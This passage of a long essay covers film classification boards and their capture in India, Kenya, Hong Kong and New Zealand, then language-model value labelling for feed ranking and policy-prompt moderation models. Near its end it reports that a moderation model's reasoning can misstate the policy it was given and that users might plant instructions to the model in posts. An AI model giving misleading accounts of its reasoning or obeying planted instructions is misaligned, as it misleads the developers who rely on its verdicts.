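*Have LEGO Products Become More Violent?* raises a problem for Graves's side. Parents who discuss a film as a panel do not need an exact definition of violence, but they watch the same increasingly violent entertainment as everyone else and may stop noticing the violence. Their ratings would then become more lenient without any of them deciding to change their standards.

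### Bans, cuts and closed boards

Boards still banned some works after they started to rate films, but outright bans have become rare. Australia refused to classify one computer game and six publications in 2024–25. Britain's BBFC refused *The Human Centipede 2* in June 2011, then passed it for adults four months later with 32 cuts. Even adults-only ratings are uncommon. Of the 1,256 cinema films that the BBFC rated in 2024, 41% got a 15 and only 4% got an 18.

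Distributors also cut films themselves to get a lower rating. Removing a few seconds can change a film's rating from 15 to 12A and bring in a younger audience. Adults at the cinema then see the shorter version too, although the board neither demanded the cut nor thought the original unsuitable for them.

Some places have closed their boards. The Supreme Court struck down Dallas's standard as too vague in 1968, but the city kept a rating board under revised rules until 1993. Sweden stopped censoring films for adults in 2011, a century after it began. Ontario closed its film board in 2019 and accepted ratings from British Columbia instead, so the people who set the standard for Ontario's ratings now answered to another province.

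## 2015 to 2026: boards under political and religious pressure

Even when a board mostly rates films, people who care about the ratings try to control its standard. Capture means control of a board or its standard by a government, pressure group or industry with its own interest in the result. A government can appoint loyal members or add new grounds for a ban, pressure groups can organise complaints, and officials can delay a film past its release date. India's board has faced accusations of most of these tactics.

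### Who controls India's board

No cinema in India may show a film without a certificate from the Central Board of Film Certification. The central government appoints the board's chairperson and its 23 other members, and the board is part of the information ministry. An examining committee watches each film and recommends a certificate. The film may then go to a second panel, the revising committee.

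Under the Cinematograph Act of 1952, the board cannot certify a film if it thinks any part is against the sovereignty of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, or decency or morality. Government guidelines add other restrictions, such as limits on the use of national emblems. The public order ground resembles a harm test, because the board can ask whether a film is likely to start a riot. But the foreign relations ground protects diplomacy, and the board used it to refuse a certificate to *No Fire Zone*, a documentary about the killing of civilians in Sri Lanka's civil war.

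In January 2015 the board's chairperson, Leela Samson, resigned, complaining of political interference, and other members followed her. The government replaced her with Pahlaj Nihalani, a film producer who had made a campaign video for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Nihalani lost the post in 2017 and then said that the ministry had put pressure on him too. The ministry denied the allegations of pressure. They are more believable because they came from two chairpersons with very different politics, though both had fallen out with the ministry by then.

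### The tribunal that India abolished

In K. A. Abbas's case in 1970, the Indian government promised film-makers an independent appeal tribunal. The Film Certification Appellate Tribunal began work in the 1980s and often overruled the board. In 2017 the board refused to certify *Lipstick Under My Burkha*, about the secret lives of four women, complaining in its letter that the story was "lady oriented, their fantasy above life". The tribunal reversed the refusal within a few months, and the film came out with an adults-only certificate.

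The government abolished the tribunal in April 2021 and sent its appeals to the High Courts. It abolished several unrelated tribunals at the same time, so there is little reason to think it was targeting film-makers. But they lost a panel that could watch a film, disagree with the board and decide quickly. High Courts are expensive and busy, and their judges are wary of deciding whether a scene is offensive. In 2020, a distributor with three weeks until release could appeal to the tribunal, but by 2026 there was no comparably quick option.

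### *Jana Nayagan* misses its release date

*Jana Nayagan* ("People's Hero") is a three-hour Tamil action film starring C. Joseph Vijay, who had announced that it would be his last. He had founded a political party, Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), and was about to contest his first election, in the state of Tamil Nadu. The producer, KVN Productions, planned to release the film on 9 January 2026, a few months before the vote.

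KVN submitted the film in mid-December. According to The News Minute's *Vijay’s Jana Nayagan certified ‘A’ after 12 cuts* (2026), KVN made the changes the examining committee wanted and was then told that the film was suitable for a U/A certificate, which lets children in with parental guidance. The board next received a complaint that the film offended religious feelings and misrepresented the armed forces, and its chairperson, Prasoon Joshi, sent the film to the revising committee. KVN wondered how anyone could complain about a film that had not been shown, and learned in court, the producer told NDTV, that the complainant was a member of the examining committee who had earlier agreed to the certificate.

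| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 January | KVN sues the board in the Madras High Court |
| 9 January | A judge orders the board to certify the film; two appeal judges suspend her order the same day |
| 15 January | The Supreme Court declines to step in |
| 27 January | The appeal judges cancel the order and send the case back |
| 9 February | KVN asks to drop the case and accepts the second review |
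| 9 March | The board calls off the review screening because a committee member is ill |
| 9 April | Footage from the film leaks online |
| May | Vijay becomes chief minister of Tamil Nadu |
| 9 July | The board issues an adults-only certificate after 12 changes |
| 23 July | The film opens |

The first judge, Justice P. T. Asha, had to decide how far the chairperson's power to reopen a case went, according to the head note to the Madras High Court's *KVN Productions LLP Versus Central Board of Film Certification* (2026). She ordered a certificate for viewers over 16, with parental guidance for younger ones. In a passage quoted by LiveLaw, she wrote that letting committee members watch a film, recommend it and then change their minds would start a "dangerous trend" and that nobody could then rely on a committee's decision.

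The appeal judges objected mainly to her procedure. She had ruled three days after KVN sued, and ThePrint's *Setback for Vijay as Madras HC sets aside single bench order* (2026) reports that the judges thought the board had not had enough time to respond. Verdictum's *Madras High Court Sets Aside Single Judge's Order Directing UA Certificate* (2026) reports that they also held she should not have considered the merits. They sided with the board on the referral itself. ETV Bharat's *Why 'Jana Nayagan' Referred To Review Committee* (2026) reports that they did so because the film showed foreign powers stirring up religious conflict in India, which was likely to disturb religious harmony.

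The appeal judges had a point about fairness to the board. But the film was due out on the day of the first ruling, so any procedure slow enough to be fair to the board would have made KVN miss its release date. Under the American rules from *Freedman*, the board would have had to go to court, whereas in Madras the producer had to sue, and the film stayed unreleased while the judges argued about how long the board needed.

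The argument about religious harmony is also weaker than it sounds. In the released film, the villain plans the religious violence and Vijay's character stops him. Objecting to this plot means objecting to any depiction of religious violence, even one that condemns it.

### The twelve changes

Deccan Chronicle's *CM Vijay's Jana Nayagan Clears Censor With 12 Cuts* (2026) lists many of the changes. The board had the film-makers delete a shot of the Indian flag falling to the ground and one of a child being burnt. They also removed the badge of a district official's office, muted or altered the words "Om" and "New India" (a slogan of Modi's government), muted two Hindu religious names, and replaced dialogue that mentioned Vijay's party. Bollywood Hungama's *CBFC censors Dr Ambedkar's visuals, mention of Vijay's political party TVK* (2026) also lists images of B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting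 of India's constitution, among the changes. By the count in Mid-day's *Jana Nayagan* (2026), most of the edits concerned politics, religion or scenes the board thought sensitive.

The burning child is the only item on that list that a harm test would obviously cover. The British board rated the film 15 on 7 January for "strong bloody violence, injury detail, sexual violence references" (BBFC, *Jana Nayagan*, 2026), and the British release was uncut. Both boards saw violence in the film, but only the Indian board was worried about what the characters called a political party.

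The cuts totalled about twenty seconds, but the delay did much more damage. Prosecutors told the court that people had viewed the pirated copy nearly 12 million times before the authorities blocked it. The final certificate was also stricter than the one the first committee had recommended, even though the film now had more cuts. The director, H. Vinoth, regretted that many of Vijay's younger fans could not see the film. In News Today's *Jana Nayagan* (2026), he explained that the team had been "running out of time to contest the cuts", so nobody challenged the twelve changes in court.

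### Was it political?

Tamil Nadu's chief minister at the time, M. K. Stalin, accused the central government of using the board as a political weapon. He was one of Vijay's rivals in the coming election and had no reason to help him, but he also opposed Modi's party. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi called the delay an attack on Tamil culture. Neither offered proof that a minister had told the board what to do. Members of Vijay's party also blamed a minister for the leak, but Modi's party and the board denied the accusation. The police arrested a freelance editor who had allegedly taken the footage from an editing facility, which suggests that the board was not the source.

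Some of the evidence is consistent with ordinary confusion. The first committee recommended a certificate within days, which would be surprising if there had been a plan to block the film from the start. Committee members also do sometimes change their minds or fall ill.

The length of the delay is harder to explain innocently. The lawsuit lasted about five weeks. After KVN dropped it, the board took another five months to review a film that one of its committees had already approved. UNB's *Vijay's Jana Nayagan likely to release in July after censor clearance* (2026) repeats a claim by unnamed sources that the revising committee had cleared the film by May, the month the board got a new chairperson. If the sources were right, the film waited two months for a certificate.

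Hindustan Times' *What really happened between the CBFC and Jana Nayagan team* (2026) reports Vinoth's claim that the delay had other causes besides the board. When someone asked him about the release date this spring, he answered, "I don't even have the courage to tell you the truth," NDTV reported. In July, after the film received its certificate, he told reporters that he was not angry with the board, though the situation had felt unfair. His claim about other causes is only weak evidence against the simplest political explanation, because a director who will need certificates for his next films has good reason to be polite about the board.

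The record shows that one committee member reversed position, that the wait was very long and that a party's name was removed, but not who wanted these things or why. Objections also came from the opposite direction. After the release, a petitioner asked the Madras High Court to make the board reconsider the certificate because of allegedly objectionable content, and the court closed the case in August (Sajeev, 2026, *Madras High Court Closes Plea Seeking Reconsideration Of “Jana Nayagan” Movie Certification*).

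### *Chardikala*: a refusal without authority

In September 2026, India's Punjab and Haryana High Court held that the board's regional officer had no power to refuse certification when he rejected the Punjabi film *Chardikala*, according to LiveLaw's *CBFC Regional Officer Lacked Authority To Refuse 'Chardikala' Film Certification* (2026).

The Act, in the text published by LiveLaw (2026), gives the board the power to refuse a film, but only after the applicant has had a chance to be heard. It also lets the central government delegate the board's powers, but only by issuing an order. These provisions determine who is responsible for a ban. One official in a regional office is much easier to pressure than a board whose members have to agree with each other and were appointed by people the public can identify. There is no evidence that anyone pressured the official in this case, and a simple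 paperwork mistake would explain it just as well. Either way, the film-makers had to go to a High Court to find out that the official had no authority to refuse their film.

### Kenya's ban on *Rafiki*

In April 2018 Kenya's film board banned *Rafiki*, Wanuri Kahiu's film about two young women in Nairobi who fall in love, saying publicly that it promoted lesbianism. The film was about to become the first Kenyan film shown at the Cannes festival. Kenyan law allows the board to refuse films that offend decency or are "undesirable in the public interest", the same words New Zealand used in 1916. The board's guidelines rule out films that "glamorize" a homosexual lifestyle.

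Kahiu said the board wanted a different ending because hers was too hopeful. If so, a sadder film about the same two women might have passed, and the board was making much the same demand that Joseph Breen made of Hollywood in the 1930s.

In September 2018 a High Court judge suspended the ban for seven days so that the film could qualify for the Oscars. She doubted that Kenyan society was so weak that one film would shake its morals. Adults filled the cinemas for a week, and no disorder followed. The High Court nevertheless upheld the ban in April 2020, and Kahiu said that she would appeal. The lack of disorder would count against the ban only under a harm test, and the board had objected to the film because it approved of something Kenyan law forbids.

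### Hong Kong adds a ground

In June 2021 Hong Kong's government instructed film censors to watch for anything that might endanger national security, and in October the legislature wrote this standard into the film censorship law. The amended law also lets the chief secretary, the city's second-highest official, have censors withdraw approval from films they have already passed. Film-makers who lose on national security grounds have to go to court, because they cannot use the review board that hears other appeals. Anyone who shows an unapproved film risks three years in prison.

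All of this is in the published law, but the law's purpose is disputed. The government said it was closing a gap in the protection of national security, while critics thought the real targets were films about the 2019 protests. *Revolution of Our Times*, a documentary about those protests, premiered at Cannes in July 2021, but its director did not release it in Hong Kong or submit it to the censors there, so there was no ruling to criticise. A ground for refusal this broad has much of its effect before a censor sees a film, and refusal statistics will not capture that effect.

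The power to withdraw approval matters most for older films. A cinema that books a certified film from 1995 cannot be sure the certificate will still be valid when the film is shown.

### *Into the River*: a complaint stops a book

New Zealand's classification system covers books, and in 2015 an application from Family First, a conservative Christian lobby group, took Ted Dawe's prize-winning novel *Into the River* off the shelves. The novel follows a Māori boy at an Auckland boarding school and includes sex, drugs and swearing. The classification office had first left it unrestricted. Family First asked for a review, and in December 2013 the review board limited the book to readers of 14 and over. In August 2015, after a request from Auckland's libraries, the office lifted the age limit.

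Family First applied for another review. On 3 September the review board's president, Don Mathieson, used his interim powers to ban anyone from selling or supplying the book while the case was pending. It was the first such order against a book under the 1993 Act, and a shop that ignored it could be fined NZ$10,000. The order was stricter than the age limit Family First had wanted.

The full board met and removed every restriction on 14 October, with Mathieson dissenting. The ban had lasted 41 days.

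Family First needed only an application and one sympathetic reading of the law to get the book banned, whereas the Legion of Decency had needed bishops and a mass pledge to frighten Hollywood. Critics accused Family First of censorship, but it had used a procedure open to others, and the libraries had used a similar one a few weeks earlier. The procedure was weak because one member could ban the book for everybody before his colleagues had considered it. The other members could outvote him, however, and they lifted the ban within six weeks.

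### Responsive or captured?

Supporters of these boards reply that someone has to decide what decency requires, and that an elected government has a better claim to choose who decides than a judge or a film company does. If voters are conservative, they argue, the board should be too, and critics who call this capture are objecting to a democratic outcome they dislike.

Kenya is the best case for the reply. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, only 14% of Kenyans thought that society should accept homosexuality. The board that banned *Rafiki* was probably doing what most Kenyans wanted, and it is hard to call that capture. But a board can follow public opinion and still be wrong to ban a film. Justice Stewart rejected the argument that majority opinion justifies a ban when New York made it in the *Lady Chatterley* case.

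The reply is much weaker in Hong Kong, where voters did not choose the government in a general election. Most opposition members had resigned from the legislature in November 2020 after the government disqualified four of them, so hardly anyone was left to vote against the new law.

In India, it is unclear which voters the board should respond to. The whole country elects the government that appoints the board, but Tamil Nadu's voters had put the film's star in office, and the board still removed his party's name. Films about politicians raise a deeper problem, because elections can keep a government honest only if voters hear from its opponents. A government's popularity therefore doesn't justify letting its appointees decide what a rival may say on screen.

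*Jana Nayagan* got its certificate two months after Vijay took office, and the party's name still had to be removed, though there was no campaign left to distort. One can defend such a cut before an election, because a blockbuster that praises a candidate just before a vote is a very effective advertisement, and other parties might reasonably object. In 2019 India's Election Commission dealt with this problem by stopping the release of a flattering film biography of Modi until voting was over. That restriction applied to the ruling party's own leader, came from a body whose job is to run elections, and ended when the election did.

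### Signs to look for

Because motives are so hard to prove, it is more useful to look at things an outsider could check.

| What to check | Suggests a responsive board | Suggests a captured one |
|---|---|---|
| How the board learns what the public thinks | It surveys ordinary viewers | It counts letters from whoever writes |
| Similar films from opposite sides | They get similar rulings | The government's friends do better |
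| The rule | It was public before the film arrived | It appeared, or changed its meaning, afterwards |
| Waiting times | They depend on length and workload | They depend on the subject |
| Appeals | Someone independent can rule before the release date | Nobody can, or only when it is too late |

No single sign is enough to judge a board. Hong Kong published its rule, but this didn't make its censors more independent. New Zealand's board acted on one group's complaint, which counts against it on the first line of the table, but it recovered because the appeal worked. The first line still matters because complaints may not reflect what most viewers think. The British rating of *The Woman in Black*, for example, drew many complaints but satisfied most viewers.

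Comparing similar films is the most informative test and the hardest to carry out, since no two films are alike. (It is easier with an AI system, because one can change the party's name in a script and resubmit it.) The actor Mansoor Ali Khan made an informal comparison in January, when he complained that the board had quickly cleared *The Kashmir Files* and *The Kerala Story 2*, which he considered religious propaganda, while it held up *Jana Nayagan*. Three films he picked himself prove very little. The board could answer him by publishing every film's submission and certificate dates, along with each cut and the reason for it. If political films on both sides wait equally long, the charge of capture becomes much harder to believe.

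## 2023 to 2026: language models score content by the values it expresses

A film board that applies a value test decides what a film expresses and how much that should count against it, usually in a single verdict. Since 2023, researchers who use language models to rank social media feeds have separated the two decisions. A model gives each post a value label, a score for how strongly the post expresses a named value such as tradition or equality. Someone then sets a value weight, a number that determines how far that value raises or lowers posts in the ranking.

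### A survey scale becomes a ranking rule

Platforms rank feeds mostly by predicted clicks, likes and comments because they can count these, but they can't count how much a post makes people despise the other political party. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) pointed out that social scientists had already defined such attitudes precisely enough for different people to score them similarly, and that these definitions can go straight into a language model's instructions. They call a ranking goal built this way a "societal objective function".

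Researchers started from a published measure of anti-democratic attitudes with eight parts, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and social distrust. They rated political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each part, for a total between 8 and 24. Then they gave GPT-4 the definitions and rating rules and had it rate the posts. On 200 posts not used to refine the instructions, the model's totals correlated with the human totals at 0.75, where 1 would mean that both ranked the posts in the same order.

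GPT-4 agreed well with the human raters on the total score but poorly on one component, "support for undemocratic practices". The raters gave 99% of posts the lowest rating on this component, but GPT-4 agreed with them on only 72.5%, so it must have rated more than a quarter of the posts too high. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of posts that supported such practices. The rating rule may also be at fault. Under it, a post gets a 2 for partisan name-calling or "emotion or exaggeration", even if it supports nothing undemocratic. To get a 3, a post must support undemocratic practices and also contain both name-calling and emotion, so a calm, polite proposal to cancel an election fits none of the three ratings.

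The team also tested whether the posts caused harm, which film boards rarely attempted. In the first experiment, the team showed most of the 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans who took part a feed arranged in one of several ways. Moving anti-democratic posts down reduced readers' animosity towards the other party by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a feed ranked by engagement. In a second experiment with 558 people, GPT-4's labels worked about as well as human ones. Readers spent as long on the feed as before.

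These effects were small and came mainly from people with weak party loyalties. The test feeds were entirely political, while politics makes up only a few percent of a normal feed. Support for undemocratic practices did not change. A feed in date order reduced animosity by about as much, so the experiments are better evidence against ranking by engagement than for ranking by values.

Readers whose feed put warnings on anti-democratic posts, without moving them, saw a much greater threat to free speech than any other group did. Readers whose feeds demoted or removed the same posts had no such concern. Jia and colleagues count this in favour of demotion and removal. But readers may not have noticed the demotions and removals, and censorship could escape objection in the same way.

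### Alexandria: from 145 values to 78

The researchers in that study chose its one goal. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead lets users choose from a library of 145 values. The values come from six existing lists, three from psychology and three about recommendation systems, Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo.

Two members of the team separately reviewed the list and removed values that a model could not identify from a single post, which left 111. They cut "Diversity of Content" because it describes a whole feed, and "Personal Preferences" because it depends too much on the reader. The team then edited the definitions. "Caring for Others", for instance, came from a study of tourism marketing on Weibo, so they removed the references to tourist boards. They then had a model label posts from the feeds of 100 users of X (formerly Twitter) and merged any two values whose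 labels had a correlation of 0.6 or more, which left 78 values.

The merging rule finds values that appear together, even if they mean different things. Two values can appear in the same posts during one news cycle and in different posts during the next. When the program merged two values, it kept the definition of whichever came first in the list. This is a reasonable shortcut in a research tool, and Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people could review the mergers. On a large platform, some users would certainly dispute them.

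Alexandria is a browser extension. It collects about 70 posts from a user's feed on X and uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each post 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user chose. The user also gives each value a weight, which sets whether it raises or lowers posts and how strongly. The extension multiplies each label by the value's weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by total, all within five to ten seconds.

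To check the labels, the team asked five people to rate about 30 posts for each of 12 values. In 81.2% of cases, the model matched the average human rating on whether the value was present. Accuracy ranged from 68.8% for "Restraint" to 100% for "Biological and Physiological Needs". The team had picked posts evenly from those where the model labelled the value absent, weak and strong. In a real feed most values are absent from most posts, so the model's accuracy there could be quite different.

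In interviews, 10 of 12 users preferred the full library to a single list. In a larger experiment, 257 people were randomly assigned either the full library or one of the six original lists, and could adjust their feeds for ten minutes. Of those with the full library, 43% turned down "Collectivism" and 41% turned down "Adherence to norms", about as many as turned down spam.

Users' apparent preferences also depended on how many values they could choose from. Users with a short list gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.50, but those with the full library gave it 0.07. The researchers attribute the difference to people choosing more specific values, such as tolerance or compassion, when they had more options. That is plausible, but it means a platform could make its users look indifferent to equality just by offering a longer list.

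### Nineteen values and a formula

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values because the theory shows which values conflict. It arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, reflect similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

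For each post, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model several generations old by late 2026, receives the text, any images and link descriptions, the 19 definitions and two example posts that the researchers labelled by hand. It returns a whole number from 0 to 6 for every value, where 6 means that the post expresses the value strongly. Each value also has a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The post's score is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying each label by its weight and adding up the results:

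score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Here v₁ to v₁₉ are the labels and w₁ to w₁₉ are the weights. The system sorts posts from the highest score to the lowest and leaves ties in X's original order. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post's security label must be four times as high as a tradition label to add the same amount to its score.

In one of the hand-labelled examples, a person filming in a war zone writes that a child who was carrying a white flag is now dead, that people are afraid of snipers, and that shooting civilians with white flags on purpose would be a war crime. The researchers gave it 6 for caring, 5 for equality (which in Schwartz's theory includes justice and protection for all), 3 for tolerance and 0 for every other value.

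Now take the paper's two imaginary users. Jeanne wants posts about the welfare of others, and Jeff wants posts about success.

| Value | Label | Jeanne's weight | Adds for Jeanne | Jeff's weight | Adds for Jeff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 6 | 1 | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| Equality | 5 | 1 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Responsibility | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Tolerance | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement, power, wealth | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
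| Score | | | 11 | | −11 |

Another post in the paper is by a former Amazon vice-president, who explains how he got promoted. GPT-4o gave it 6 for achievement and 3 for power, but 0 for wealth, even though he mentions his pay. The post scores −9 for Jeanne and 9 for Jeff, so they would see these posts in opposite order.

The arithmetic is easy to check, but the labels are more debatable. The researchers gave the war post 0 for lawfulness, though its author appeals to the laws of war, and another reader might have given it 5. GPT-4o receives this example every time it labels a post, so one doubtful score could affect thousands of others. The example works rather like O'Connor's list of past cuts, which British examiners came to use as rules, except that the researchers published their example in full.

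Adding up the scores also limits what users can ask for. Jeanne cannot request only the posts about public safety that concern politics, because each weight applies to every post.

### What a zero hides

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues label a post 0 for a value if the post either does not mention that value or contradicts it. For tradition, a weather forecast and a joke that ridicules church weddings both get 0.

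This makes the labels poorly suited to the work of film boards, which mostly looked for offences against a value, such as contempt for religion or mockery of marriage. A user who gives tradition a weight of 1 will see more posts that honour it, but cannot rank the joke about weddings below the weather forecast. A censor could try to suppress the joke with a negative weight on independent thought, but that would also suppress a lot of philosophy.

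The simplest solution is to define the offence as a separate value, such as "contempt for religion", and give it a negative weight. Jia's team did much the same when they labelled anti-democratic attitudes rather than democratic ones. A scale that ran below zero would also work.

The zero also matters to people who monitor platforms. If a platform replaces a hundred weather forecasts with a hundred attacks on tradition, an auditor who adds up the tradition labels will find no change, because both score zero.

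Replies have a related problem, because the system averages the labels of all the posts in a conversation. If someone's boast about a promotion scores 6 for achievement, a critical reply that would score 0 on its own gets 3. The reply then rises in the feeds of people who asked to see more achievement.

### Could users recognise their own values?

In March 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 141 American users of X and collected posts from their feeds. A 57-question survey identified the values each person held most strongly. In each of four rounds, the researchers gave one of a participant's top values a weight of 1 and all other values a weight of 0. They showed the participant two unlabeled feeds side by side, one ranked by that value and the other in X's own order, and asked which contained more of the value.

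Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised caring 89.7% of the time and independent action 62.0%, but did no better than chance on respect (47.1%), which Schwartz calls interpersonal conformity.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all nineteen. They then tried to tell their own feed from X's, and succeeded in 63.4% of rounds. The success rate was 72.6% for people who had moved one slider and 61.5% for those who had moved more, but it changed little as more sliders were added after the second. The researchers had not planned the comparison between one slider and several, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rate.

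Both experiments measured whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they would want to use it. The paper also reports that the order of users' chosen feeds barely correlated with X's order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1), and concludes that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. The correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a randomly shuffled feed would also score about zero. Better evidence is that people's slider settings matched their survey answers moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.39. Each person used the system for only one session, so nobody knows whether they would still want these feeds after a month.

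### Do the labels match what people see?

The team compared GPT-4o's labels with human ratings of about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. On the scale from 0 to 6, the model's labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 on average. A single person's rating differed from the average of the others by 1.07. By this measure the model did slightly better than a typical person, though it did slightly worse on novelty, achievement and personal security.

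A typical person is not a hard opponent here. The ratings came from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, who had trained 1,079 Americans to rate posts and still found little agreement. They measured whether two people who read the same post ranked the 19 values in a similar order, and the average correlation was only 0.201. (People agree more on easier tasks. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two annotators who each had to pick one main value out of ten for short Russian texts made the same choice 62.4% of the time.)

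GPT-4o did worse than people at putting the values in order. Without extra training, its correlation with individual raters was 0.165, lower than the raters' correlation with each other. This is compatible with a small average error, because a model can stay close to the human average, including the many zeros, and still put the values in the wrong order. Epstein and colleagues warn that the correlation is a harsh measure, since changing a single label from 0 to 1 can change the order a lot. After they trained the model further on 600 posts that people had mostly agreed on, its correlation rose to 0.294.

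A stronger model may imitate the average reader better, but readers would still disagree about which values a post expresses. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held a value more strongly differed from others in how likely they were to see it in a post. The choice of raters is therefore part of the standard, and a platform that recruited them mainly from one religion or party could get different labels from the same definitions. Epstein and colleagues propose predicting what each individual will see, and with 25 calibration questions per person they raised agreement to 0.334. This suits a personal feed but would not suit a public rule, because an author needs a single standard to comply with.

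### Policy prompts

A developer can also skip the separate labels and weights and give the model a written rule, called a policy prompt, each time it judges a piece of content. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two models built for this purpose, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, both free to download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an older kind of classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of examples that people have marked as safe or unsafe, so changing the policy means training it again. A gpt-oss-safeguard model takes the policy and the content together and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so the developer can change the policy by editing its text.

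OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. It adds that the models can label content for purposes other than safety. A developer could therefore test for values as easily as for harms, for example by pasting in New York's 1954 law and asking which film scripts present adultery as "desirable, acceptable or proper".

OpenAI's published scores come from safety policies, so they don't measure the model's accuracy on such a test. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal evaluation in which the model received several policies at once and got credit only if it was right about all of them.

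| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

F1 is a score that falls when a model misses bad content or flags harmless content, and ToxicChat is a public set of messages to a chatbot. The results in the first column may be better than they look. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. But OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so outsiders cannot work out the accuracy on a single one.

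The report describes two limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a platform. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

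The report also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that do not reflect the policy it received, so it may mislead a developer who reads it to find out why a post failed. Users could also try to mislead the model by writing instructions to it into their posts, a risk Jia's team raised in 2023. When OpenAI tested the two models as chatbots, which is not their intended use, the larger one resisted 72.8% of attempts to make it say a forbidden phrase and the smaller one 51.2%.

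OpenAI already uses this method in its own products. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind the public models, checks images and videos from the company's generators, blocks unsafe ones, and reviews conversations about biology and self-harm. These checks mostly test for harm. The social network Bluesky already has some of the tools needed to moderate by user-chosen values, since it lets people subscribe to different ranking algorithms and moderation services.

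### When someone else sets the weights

Jeff can push the war post to the bottom of his own feed without affecting anyone else. But suppose a government at war orders a platform to apply Jeff's weights to every user. The labels and the formula stay the same, and the post now scores −11 for Jeanne too. In the first experiment, participants saw only the top 20 of roughly 270 posts, so almost no one would see a post at the bottom of such a ranking. The government would have censored the post without deleting it, and could word its order entirely in terms of "caring" and "equality", with no mention of the war.

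This would be clumsy censorship, because the same weights would also bury appeals for flood victims. Schwartz's values are too broad for most censors. Alexandria's method accepts any idea with a concrete definition, so a government could add a more precise value of its own, such as "disrespect for the armed forces", which is close to the complaint that held up *Jana Nayagan*. A policy prompt could be even more precise.

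Users might not notice. In the group that could move all nineteen sliders, people picked out their own feed in only about 61% of rounds, although they had set the weights themselves and could see both feeds. A user who doesn't know that the weights exist, and has no other feed to compare with, would probably do worse. Users might notice extreme weights, so a cautious government would choose small ones.

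Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine which values a system promotes or who chooses them, and that people with bad intentions could use it to spread harmful content. They also point out that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, so a system that demotes partisan hostility may demote legitimate protest, and they recommend balancing several values. They defend the method mainly by arguing that platforms already favour some values without admitting it, and that an explicit goal is easier to monitor, though the second point holds only if the platform publishes the goal.

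In an earlier version of their paper, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask what would happen if a platform or state used the technique to force values on a population. They suggest that users could re-rank posts privately on their own devices. This would help Jeanne if the platform sent her the war post but ranked it last. But a browser extension can only reorder the posts the platform sends, and Kolluri and colleagues concede that theirs has no access to the rest of X's posts. They add that the mobile apps of large platforms generally prevent this kind of change.

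Private choice is also risky, because people may turn down every value they dislike and stop encountering people who disagree with them. The same earlier version notes that the evidence for such bubbles on social media is still weak. As one remedy, it proposes limiting how far a user can move a value away from what the rest of the population sees. But a state that wanted everyone to see more patriotism could set that limit to suit itself.

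The other safeguard is to audit feeds with the same labels. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this for X and found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in participants' feeds. On their measure, which gives more weight to posts near the top, values centred on the self averaged 4.14 and those centred on society 1.55. X's algorithm may favour the first group, or people may post more about pleasure than about justice. To tell which, an auditor needs to know which posts the algorithm could choose from. Epstein and colleagues collected posts from both X's recommended feed and the feed of accounts each user follows, partly so that later studies could compare them. That comparison would still miss posts from accounts a user doesn't follow if the platform never recommended them to anyone.

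## 2025 to 2026: how well machines judge values

In the tests of Alexandria and the Schwartz-based feeds, models mostly found the same values in a post as an average reader did. To moderate for a community, a model also has to know what the community approves of and apply any written rule it is given instead of its usual one. Researchers tested both abilities in 2026, and models did much worse.

### What fifteen Reddit communities liked

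*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise the comments that a community values. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, including r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/socialism. A comment counted as valued if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was in its community's top 5%, and as not valued if it was below the 70th percentile. Leaving out the comments in between makes the task easier than sorting a real thread.

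The researchers measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen valued comment a higher score than a randomly chosen other comment. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Assuming that the least toxic comments are the most valued | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | 0.53 |
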